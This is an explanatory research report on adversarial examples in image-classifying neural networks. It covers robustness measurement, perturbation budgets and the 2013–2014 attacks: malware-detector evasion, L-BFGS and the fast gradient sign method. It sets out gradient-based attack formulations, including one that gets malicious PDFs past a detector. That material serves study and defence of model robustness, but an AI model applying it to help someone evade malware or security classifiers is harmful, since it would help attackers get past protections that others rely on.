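# The Adversarial Vulnerability of Standard Deep Neural Networks

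## Standard networks, small perturbations and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it, though a person would still classify it correctly. Researchers have studied the effect most closely in photographs. A deep neural network (a model made of many layers of simple numerical operations, with up to many millions of adjustable weights) can correctly label more than nine in ten ordinary test photographs, then mislabel nearly all of them after pixel changes that a viewer would hardly notice. The same altered photographs often fool networks of quite different design, so *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) treats the weakness as a systematic property of deep learning and not as a fault in particular implementations. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe this view, that standard networks are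 weakly robust, as widely recognised, but argue against it in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*

In this report, a standard network has a common architecture (arrangement of layers), and its designers adjusted its weights only to lower its average error on unaltered examples.

### From pixels to a label

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Image files store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. ImageNet, the other common test collection, has larger photographs. At the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, each contains 150,528 numbers.

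A classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that takes such a list $x$ and returns one score per class, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The network's answer, $\hat y(x)$, is the class with the highest score. A fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Training chooses $\theta$. It needs a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class $y$ a low probability. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability: about 0.01 if the network gives the right class 99%, about 4.6 if it gives it 1%. Training then looks for weights that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples small:

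$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i).$$

Training uses gradient descent. A computer calculates the gradient $\nabla_\theta L$, which measures how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction. It repeats this many thousands of times on small random batches of photographs. The average loss covers only the training photographs $x_i$, so a slightly altered copy of one has no effect on it unless someone adds that copy to the training set.

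An attacker can use the same calculus, holding the weights fixed and differentiating the loss with respect to the input. The resulting gradient, $\nabla_x L$, has 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 photograph, one for each colour value. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases, so the attacker knows which values to brighten and which to darken. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes attack and training as optimisation problems over the same loss, which the attacker raises by changing the input and the trainer lowers by changing the weights. The paper's main attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps that increase the loss and returns to the allowed region after each one.

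### How large is a small change?

The allowed region needs a definition, and that calls for a way to measure the change $\delta$ between the original and the altered photograph. Two norms dominate the literature. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_d^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

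The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest norm a perturbation may have. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set the budgets for its public leaderboard of the same name at 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. These budgets remain in use, and *VanillaBench* (2026) sorts its robust models by them.

A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value up or down by 8 of its 255 steps. If all 3,072 values move by the full amount, the straight-line distance is

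$$\sqrt{3072 \times (8/255)^2} \approx 55.4 \times 0.0314 \approx 1.74,$$

and no perturbation within the budget can go further than that. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, supply something to compare it with. Two images of pure random noise at CIFAR-10 size have an expected squared distance of 3,072/6 = 512, so they lie roughly 22.6 apart, thirteen times as far as the attacker can travel. Noise is a poor stand-in for photographs, though. A more telling comparison comes from Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, who searched the CIFAR-10 training set for the closest pair of photographs with different labels. The pair was 0.212 apart in L∞, or about 54 steps out of 255. The attacker gets 8.

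The L2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of 2.3 steps to every value in the photograph, or of 127 steps to a single value. Some changes within the L2 budget therefore exceed the L∞ budget, and vice versa, so a robustness figure means little unless the norm is stated.

Croce and colleagues used thresholds from the literature, which were chosen so that the true label should stay the same for every allowed perturbation. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls 8/255 unrealistically strong, because even simple detection algorithms identified the altered images almost perfectly. This objection is fair if the question is whether an attack would get past a system that has such detectors, but it is weaker if the question is why such a small change to a photograph alters the answer of a network that had labelled it correctly. In *On Evaluating Adversarial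 Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm budgets match real threats badly, but defend them because a model that fails under such a narrow attack will almost certainly fail under a more realistic one. Withstanding attacks within a norm budget does not show that a model would withstand realistic ones.

### Threat models and two kinds of accuracy

The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, may do and knows. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. The most important assumption about knowledge is the white-box one, where the attacker can use the model's weights and gradients. An attacker without them can mount a transfer attack, computing the perturbation on one model and using it against another. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume that the attacker knows exactly how a defence works, as cryptographers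 do with ciphers, and to design an adaptive attack to defeat that specific defence. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands attackers who know less, but withstanding those attackers does not guarantee that it withstands white-box attacks.

With a threat model in place, accuracy splits into two quantities. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy demands more. In the notation of Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, slightly adapted:

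$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat y(x_i) = y_i\big],$$

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat y(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\big].$$

Here $n$ is the number of test photographs, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the budget allows leaving a photograph unchanged.

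Some researchers report the minimal perturbation instead, the size of the smallest change that alters the network's answer on a given input:

$$r(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : \hat y(x+\delta) \neq \hat y(x)\}.$$

Robust accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly and whose minimal perturbation is larger than $\varepsilon$. A photograph with a minimal perturbation of 3/255 therefore counts as a failure at the usual budget of 8/255 and as a success at 2/255. A robust accuracy of zero at 8/255 doesn't show whether the network already fails at 1/255 or only at 7/255. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that even a robust accuracy of 90% is an average over the data and gives no information about the samples that are easiest to attack.

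### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Robustness is hard to measure because the network must be correct for every allowed perturbation. For a CIFAR-10 photograph with no values near the ends of the range, the usual budget lets each stored value take 17 levels, from 8 below the original to 8 above. This gives $17^{3072}$ possible pictures, a number with about 3,780 digits. One misclassified picture is enough to show that the network is not robust on that photograph, but proving that it is robust requires ruling out errors on all of them. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works in general.

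Random sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion trials. A tester who tries a million random cases has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail. An attack is far better at finding failures because it follows the gradient, but it can still miss them.

In practice, evaluators run attacks and count a photograph as robust if the network labels it correctly and every attack on it fails. Suppose a network labels 950 of 1,000 test photographs correctly and a weak attack succeeds on 400 of those, so the measured robust accuracy is 55%. If a better attack succeeds on 940 of the 950, the figure drops to 1% for the same network. Adding attacks can never raise the measured robust accuracy, so it is an upper bound on the true value.

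Attacks can miss adversarial examples because they use too few steps or a badly chosen step size. They can also miss them because of gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. On the RobustBench leaderboard, for example, one network with an added block designed for stability scored 71.28% against AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of four attacks. Evaluators then added a transfer attack, computed on the ordinary robust model that the network was derived from. The score fell to 64.20% because the transfer attack found perturbations within the budget that AutoAttack had missed.

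*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a test of the attack used to evaluate a defense. The evaluator modifies the defended model so that it is guaranteed to have adversarial examples, then runs the same attack on the modified model. If the attack also fails there, its failure on the original model is not evidence of robustness.

Proofs can give a lower bound on a network's true robust accuracy. Prach and Lampert work with 1-Lipschitz networks, whose list of scores never changes by more than the input does in L2 distance. If the correct class leads every other by more than $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$, no perturbation within an L2 budget of $\varepsilon$ can change the prediction. The share of test inputs with such a lead is the certified robust accuracy. Certificates tend to be far too pessimistic for networks that were not trained for them, but a tight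 certificate leaves little uncertainty about the true value. For example, a small five-layer network on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

Fragility is therefore easier to demonstrate than robustness. Anyone can confirm that a network is fragile by running it on the perturbed photographs and checking its answers. Without a proof, a claim that a network is robust rests on a failure to find such photographs.

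### Three readings of "weakly robust"

The statement that standard architectures are weakly robust can mean three things. The architecture reading is that no setting of the weights would make a network of common design both accurate and robust. The training reading is that such weights exist but ordinary training does not find them. The data reading is that too many rules fit the training examples for any learner to tell, from those examples alone, which rule is robust.

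Each experiment or theorem in this literature bears on one or more of these readings, and people often cite a result for one as if it settled another. The closest precedent for this division is in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018), which lists four mutually exclusive possibilities: no robust classifier exists; finding one takes too much data; finding one takes too much computation; or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. The last two fall under the training reading. The first is broader than the architecture reading because it rules out robust classifiers of every form, and human vision is an argument against it.

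The explanation that blames the architecture is the easiest to test, because one robust network with a common design would refute it. Yang and colleagues came close to such an example by training a wide residual network, a common design, for robustness with the test photographs included in the training data. It reached 100.00% clean and 99.99% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, almost exactly 8/255. Training on the test photographs breaks the normal rules, as they admit, and the adversarial figure is an upper bound, like any other adversarial accuracy measured with attacks. The result shows that the design can represent a function that resists strong attacks around all those photographs, but not that it can represent one that also works on unseen photographs. On unseen photographs, RobustBench reports that WideResNet-28-10 has 0% adversarial accuracy after standard training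 and 67.73% after adversarial training (training on perturbed inputs computed afresh against the current weights) with 20 million extra synthetic images. That comparison is strong evidence against blaming the architecture alone, but because both the training and the data changed, it doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

A proof in a simplified setting supports the view that training makes networks fragile. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies two-layer networks on datasets for which a robust network provably exists, and shows that an idealised form of gradient descent, once it fits the data, still converges to a fragile one.

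Prach and Lampert also give a proof for the data reading. In their construction, each input has $d$ entries. All but the last are $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and a fixed but arbitrary rule maps them to a label, also $+1$ or $-1$. The last entry is the label multiplied by a tiny number. A learner that uses only the sign of the last entry is always right, but an attacker can erase that entry with a tiny perturbation. A robust learner has to learn the rule from the large entries, and because the rule is arbitrary, it cannot infer the labels of unseen combinations from those it has seen. Prach and Lampert prove that for any number of training examples there is a family of such problems on which every learning algorithm averages below 51% robust accuracy, although a perfectly robust classifier exists for each problem.

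Bubeck and colleagues proved that when a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples suffice to find it, given unlimited computation. This is compatible with Prach and Lampert's result, because the number of examples in the theorem grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. Prach and Lampert's family has $2^{2^{d-1}}$ candidates, so even the logarithm is exponential in $d$. Which case real photographs resemble is an empirical question. Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes and found that each doubling of the data raised certified robust accuracy by about 5%, while extra computation helped much less. They also built a single architecture that reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified robust accuracy (at an L2 budget of 36/255), depending only on the training loss.

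## The 2013 experiments that found adversarial examples

In 2013 two groups separately used gradients to find inputs that a trained classifier gets wrong. One group worked on computer security. The other wanted to know what image networks had learned, and its results started the research on adversarial examples in standard deep networks.

### Evading a malware detector

Starting in 2004, security researchers showed that a few well-chosen words could get a spam email past a linear filter, which adds up one weight per word and blocks the message if the total is too high. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, recall that many people then expected nonlinear classifiers to be harder to fool. They quote a 2013 test in which the most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear classifier. They think the attack did so poorly because it suited linear classifiers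 and was too simple for nonlinear ones.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, built a better attack for the same task, telling malicious PDF files from harmless ones. They described each file by about 100 counts, one for each keyword in its internal structure. It is easy to add keywords to a PDF but hard to remove them without corrupting the file, so the attack could only raise counts. If $g(x)$ is the classifier's score, with high values for malicious files, the attacker starts from a file $x_0$ and solves

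$$\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_0\|_1 \le d_{\max}, \quad x \ge x_0.$$

The L1 norm here is the number of added keywords. The attack limits this number to $d_{\max}$ because a larger file takes longer to transmit and so infects fewer machines, as Biggio, Corona and colleagues explained in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014). The attack is essentially the projected gradient descent that Mądry and colleagues used in 2017, except that its steps lower $g$ instead of raising a loss.

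The main targets were support vector machines (SVMs), which place the boundary between two classes to leave the widest possible gap. A linear SVM almost always classified a malicious file as harmless once it contained 5 to 10 added keywords. SVMs with a curved boundary did somewhat better.

Small neural networks with a single hidden layer seemed much more robust, mostly because of a weakness in the attack. Such a network outputs a probability $p$ that the file is malicious, and its gradient contains the factor $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.9999$ this factor is about 0.0001, so the descent hardly moves. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that rewards resemblance to known harmless files. This gave the descent a direction to follow where the network's gradient was flat, and many more malicious files evaded detection. The flat gradients had the same effect as gradient masking, although nobody had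 intended them as a defence.

The attack also worked when it was computed on a substitute instead of the real detector. Biggio and colleagues trained the substitute on only 100 files, labelled by the real detector. Files altered using the substitute evaded the real detector only slightly less often than files altered using the real detector itself. Biggio and Roli count this as the first experiment to show that attacks transfer between classifiers, though only between classifiers of the same type.

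One demonstration used images from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels. The attack altered a 3 until a classifier labelled it 7, although the result only weakly resembled a 7. The attack was not designed to keep the change too small to notice. Biggio and Roli later described this as the first such attack on nonlinear algorithms on MNIST, but according to the 2013 paper, the classifier was a linear SVM trained on 100 digits.

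### The nearest image with a different label

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would change its predicted class. According to Biggio and Roli, the team wanted to visualise what networks had learned, and expected that turning one class into another would visibly alter the object or its background.

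The experiments tested the assumption of local smoothness, which holds that every image $x + r$ within some small radius $\varepsilon$ of a training image $x$ gets a high probability of the correct class. Deep networks recognised the same object from different viewpoints, in photographs whose pixel values are far apart, so people assumed they could also handle near-copies. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) adds that vision researchers were then coming to believe that distances between a network's internal features matched how similar two images look to people.

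To test the assumption, Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label $l$ and looked for the nearest image that the network $f$ would give that label:

$$\min_r \; \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

The last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values within the valid range. The first is awkward because a label changes abruptly and so supplies no gradient. They replaced it with a loss that falls smoothly as the network moves towards $l$:

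$$\min_r \; c\,\|r\| + L(x+r, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

If $c$ is large, the change stays small but may fail to alter the label. If $c$ is small, the attack succeeds with a larger change than it needs. The attacker therefore solves the problem repeatedly for different values of $c$. (The paper describes looking for the smallest $c$ that works, but with $c$ multiplying the size of the change, it is the largest workable $c$ that gives the smallest change.)

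For each $c$ they used L-BFGS, an optimisation method that estimates from the last few gradients how the slope is changing, and so needs fewer steps than plain gradient descent. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, note that this is computationally feasible because the attacker adjusts only the pixel values. There are 784 of these for MNIST and about 147,000 for the ImageNet network they studied, whereas training may have to adjust hundreds of millions of weights.

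L-BFGS may not find the smallest perturbation, so the distances it finds are upper bounds on the minimum. These bounds seem to have been fairly tight. *DeepFool* (2015) introduced an attack that treats the nearby class boundaries as flat, steps to the closest one and repeats. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that this attack finds perturbations only slightly smaller than those from L-BFGS and runs more than 30 times faster.

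Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network. One target was AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. They altered randomly chosen photographs until AlexNet labelled them all "ostrich", and the average distortion over 64 images was 0.006508. They define distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value,

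$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x'_i - x_i)^2},$$

on a scale from 0 to 1, so the typical change was about 1.7 of the 255 steps in an image file. They also fooled a car detector built on a network of about a billion weights that had learned its features from YouTube images without labels. Fragility was therefore not confined to networks that had learned all their features from labelled examples.

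The experiments compared six models on MNIST. The second column gives the weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. The distortion is the average amount needed to reduce accuracy on the training images to 0%. Multiplying it by 28, the square root of the number of pixels in an image (784), gives the L2 distance.

| Model | Weight decay | Test error | Distortion | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
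| Linear | 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear | 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear | 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.00001 to 0.000001 | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.00001 to 0.000001 | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder features with a linear classifier | 0.000001 | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

All these distortions are about nine times AlexNet's 0.0065 or more. A change of 0.06 is about 15 steps out of 255, which is small but much easier to see than a change of 0.0065.

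### Random noise of the same size and larger

To test whether any disturbance would make a network fail, Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel independently by a random amount. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the two networks with two hidden layers, although it was larger than the adversarial distortion for either one. At a standard deviation of 1, the digits were hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Accuracy was 0% on the adversarial examples shown beside them, which had a distortion of about 0.06.

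The geometry of a linear classifier explains most of the gap. Its boundary is flat, so only movement straight towards the boundary brings an image closer to it. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves a 784-pixel image a distance of about 2.8, but typically only 0.1 in any given direction. The attack needed about 1.7 on average, all of it towards the boundary. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proved more generally that, for linear classifiers, robustness to random noise exceeds adversarial robustness by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values.

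Szegedy and colleagues instead suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of very low probability that are close to almost every image, much as there is a rational number close to every real number. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that this does not explain why training would produce such a strange rule. Tabacof and Valle tested whether the examples are isolated points by adding noise to 125 adversarial images per model, 100 times each. The images left the wrong class completely only when the noise was considerably stronger than the perturbation that had put them there. This shows that the wrong answers fill whole regions, although the regions around the original images were more stable still.

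### Do the examples fool other networks?

Some adversarial perturbations also fooled networks they were not computed for, so they did not merely exploit accidents of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues computed adversarial versions of MNIST training images on each of the six models and tested them on the other five. Examples computed on the network with 200 units per layer caused a 20.3% error rate on the network with 100, and examples computed on the 100-unit network caused a 6.6% error rate on the 200-unit one. Larger Gaussian noise caused no errors on either network.

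Some perturbations therefore carry over, but most failed on the other network. Some of the higher error rates in the table are also weaker evidence of transfer than they appear. The linear model with the most weight decay misclassified 22.7% of the examples made for the one with the least, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images. The examples made for the model with the most weight decay transferred best, with error rates of 48.1% and 47% on the two deep networks, but their perturbations were more than twice as large as those made for the deep networks.

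All these models had learned from the same digits, which might explain the overlap. To check, the researchers split the 60,000 training digits into two halves. They trained networks A (two hidden layers of 100 units) and B (layers of 123 and 456 units) on one half, and C, with the same design as A, on the other. They attacked the test digits first with minimal perturbations of about 0.06, and again with the same perturbations scaled up to 0.1.

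| Examples computed on | Shown to | Training digits | Errors at about 0.06 | Errors at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | same half | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A | same half | 6.25% | 96% |
| A | C | different halves | 5.9% | 43% |
| B | C | different halves | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | A | different halves | 8.2% | 27% |
| C | B | different halves | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise | A, B and C | | 2.2% to 2.6% | 2.6% to 2.8% |

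Minimal perturbations from a network trained on the other half raised the error rate by only 3 to 6 percentage points, from about 2% on unaltered test digits. Enlarged perturbations caused errors on 22% to 50% of the digits, while noise of the same size caused errors on less than 3%. Adversarial examples therefore cannot come entirely from memorising particular training images. The choice of training images still matters a great deal, because nearly every enlarged example transferred between networks A and B, which were trained on the same digits.

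The experiment cannot show whether the networks share weaknesses because of the data or because of how they were trained. Both halves of the data came from the same collection, and all three networks were fully connected, with the same kind of unit and the same training procedure. The digits may contain patterns that any accurate learner picks up, as later work on features proposed, or training may lead similar networks to similar decision boundaries.

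### How much each layer can magnify a change

Szegedy and colleagues also asked how a tiny change in the pixels could become a large one in the output. A layer $\phi_k$ has a Lipschitz bound $L_k$ if it never magnifies a change by more than that factor:

$$\|\phi_k(x) - \phi_k(x+r)\| \le L_k \|r\| \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } r.$$

For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix and sets negative results to zero, the matrix's largest singular value (the most it can stretch any vector) is an upper bound on the factor by which the layer can increase the distance between two inputs, because setting negatives to zero never increases a distance. Multiplying the layer bounds gives a bound for the whole network. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for AlexNet's five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its three fully connected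 layers. Their product is about 793,000, leaving out the normalisation layers.

A small product would have proved the network robust, but a large one proves very little, as "Intriguing properties of neural networks" points out. Under the rule for certified robustness, the correct class's score would have to lead by about 561,000 for a network with this bound to be certified at an L2 budget of 0.5. An ordinary classifier's scores are nowhere near that far apart, so the certificate is useless, though the network could still be robust.

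The product assumes that each layer's most stretched output points exactly along the direction that the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, measured how much this assumption inflates the bound, using networks with only two inputs so that a grid search could come close to the true constant. For a ten-layer network, the product was 19,248 and the grid search gave 17.1. For AlexNet, *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives an estimate of 2,510 by analysis, 1.44 as the largest local value around 500 sampled images, and 0.0073 from comparing pairs of images. The last figure is not evidence of robustness, because an attacker would not choose the direction from one photograph to another.

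Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising large layer bounds during training. On a small MNIST network, they also tried mixing a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training data. Error on unmodified test images fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone, but they did not report whether the network had become harder to attack.

### Was it a discovery about deep networks?

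In the MNIST comparison, the least penalised linear classifier failed at a distortion of 0.062, between the 0.058 and 0.065 of the two deep networks. A linear classifier also cannot have scattered pockets, because each of its classes occupies a single region with flat sides. Its fragility therefore cannot come from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Tabacof and Valle repeated the comparison with a convolutional network and likewise found the linear model no more susceptible.

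Tanay and Griffin argue that the two kinds of failure are nonetheless different. Linear classifiers on MNIST fail under changes that people can see and interpret, whereas deep networks on ImageNet fail under faint patterns that look like noise. To turn an MNIST 3 into a 7, for example, the attack on a linear classifier roughly subtracts the average 3 and adds the average 7. But this comparison changes both the model and the images, and the 2013 paper has no linear classifier on ImageNet to separate their effects.

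*Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, a 2015 blog post by Andrej Karpathy, describes a linear classifier trained on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. With very weak regularisation, almost invisible perturbations could make the classifier give the wrong class 100% confidence. Stronger regularisation made the necessary changes noticeable, as it had on MNIST. The post shows pictures but doesn't measure the distances between the original and altered photographs. Still, its results suggest that the success of faint perturbations depends more on the images and the regularisation than on depth.

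However, that linear classifier was right on only about 3% of photographs, so its mistakes are unsurprising. AlexNet was among the best image classifiers of its day, and the small deep networks on MNIST made less than a quarter as many test errors as the best linear model while being about as easy to fool. Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep networks' much higher accuracy had not made them robust. The vulnerability they shared with linear models became the starting point for the next explanation, that deep networks are fragile because they behave too much like linear ones.

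## The fast gradient sign attack and the linear explanation

A year after the first experiments on deep networks, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the networks are easy to fool because they are too linear. In a linear model, many tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the score. Common networks behave almost linearly near any given input, so an attacker should be able to fool them by computing the gradient once and taking a single step.

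### Many small changes add up

A linear model with weights $w$ gives an input $x$ of $n$ values the score $w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \eta$. If no value may move by more than $\varepsilon$, the attacker does best to raise every value that has a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lower every value that has a negative one, which is $\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Each value then adds $\varepsilon|w_i|$ to the score. If the weights have average size $m$, the total shift is

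$$w \cdot \eta = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon m n.$$

The budget limits the size of each change but not how many there are, so the shift grows with the number of inputs.

Take a CIFAR-10 photograph with 3,072 values, weights that are all 0.01 in size, and the usual budget of 8/255. The aligned perturbation shifts the score by

$$3072 \times 0.01 \times 0.0314 \approx 0.96,$$

although no single value contributes more than about 0.0003. If the attacker tosses a coin for each sign instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the shift has a standard deviation of only

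$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times 0.0314 \approx 0.017.$$

The two perturbations are equally large, but the aligned one is about 55 times as effective, and 55 is the square root of 3,072.

Whether a shift of 0.96 changes the label depends on how widely the scores of ordinary pictures spread. Suppose half the weights are +0.01 and half are −0.01, and every value in the pictures is an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of $0.01 \times \sqrt{3072/12} = 0.16$, so the shift is six times the standard deviation. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography", because the model responds only to the signal that lines up with its weights, even if other signals in the image are much stronger. In real photographs, however, neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, and training adapts the weights to this, so the scores can spread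 much more widely.

### One gradient step

Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers favour nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. The common ReLU unit passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a network of ReLUs consists of many linear pieces joined together. Older networks used sigmoid units, which have an S-shaped response, but practitioners tuned them to stay mostly in the middle of the S, where the curve is almost straight.

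If the loss is close to linear around a photograph $x$, then

$$L(\theta, x+\eta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \eta \cdot \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y).$$

This has the same form as the linear score, with the gradient in place of the weights. The best perturbation within an L∞ budget is therefore

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

and it should raise the loss by about $\varepsilon \|\nabla_x L\|_1$, where the L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the gradient's entries. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs only one gradient per image, which makes it much cheaper than the L-BFGS attack of 2013.

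The best-known demonstration used a photograph of a panda and GoogLeNet, a deep convolutional network trained on ImageNet. A perturbation with $\varepsilon = 0.007$ changed the network's classification. On GoogLeNet's input scale, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked whole test sets. Several of these tests used maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions.

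| Model | Images | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Logistic regression | MNIST 3s and 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not given |

Logistic regression misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered 3s and 7s. Because the model is linear and has two classes, FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation within the budget. The model still classifies a digit correctly after the attack only if the digit's original score was on the correct side of the boundary by more than $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which was true of just 1% of the digits.

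The MNIST budget of 0.25 is large. Changing all 784 pixels by that much, or 64 steps out of 255, moves a digit an L2 distance of 7, about four times as far as Szegedy and colleagues needed on average for their small deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, and that people can easily read the altered digits. But success at this distance is weak evidence of near-linearity, because the gradient only has to point in a roughly useful direction. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 is not comparable with 8/255, because preprocessing had rescaled the pixel values to a standard deviation of about 0.5.

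### Predictions of the linear view

If a network is nearly linear, its scores should change along straight lines as an attacker moves away from an image. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a maxout network's ten class scores for an MNIST image of a 4 as they varied $\varepsilon$. The scores followed straight segments, and the wrong answers filled a long unbroken stretch of $\varepsilon$ values rather than scattered pockets.

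The linear view also offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer. Networks trained on the same task may all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data, and so make the same mistakes. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues computed examples on a deep maxout network and gave them to a shallow softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is far from linear because it recognises a class only near a stored point. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same class 84.6% of the time. The RBF network and the maxout network did so 54.3% of the time. The difference supports the linear view, but 54.3% is still high for a choice among nine wrong digits. Goodfellow and colleagues infer that the RBF network is partly linear too, though they accept that their hypothesis does not explain every shared mistake. Alternatively,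 some digits may resemble each other, which would make any two classifiers agree more often.

A linear score keeps growing as an input moves away from the data, so nearly linear models should give confident answers to meaningless inputs. Given 10,000 images of random noise, an ordinary maxout network assigned more than 50% probability to some digit in 98.35% of cases. The shallow softmax classifier did so in 59.8% of cases, and the RBF network never did. Under FGSM the RBF network was wrong 55.4% of the time, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and when the researchers tried deeper models with enough of this nonlinearity to resist attack, none could fit even the training data well. They concluded that the near-linearity that makes networks easy to train also makes them vulnerable to small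 perturbations.

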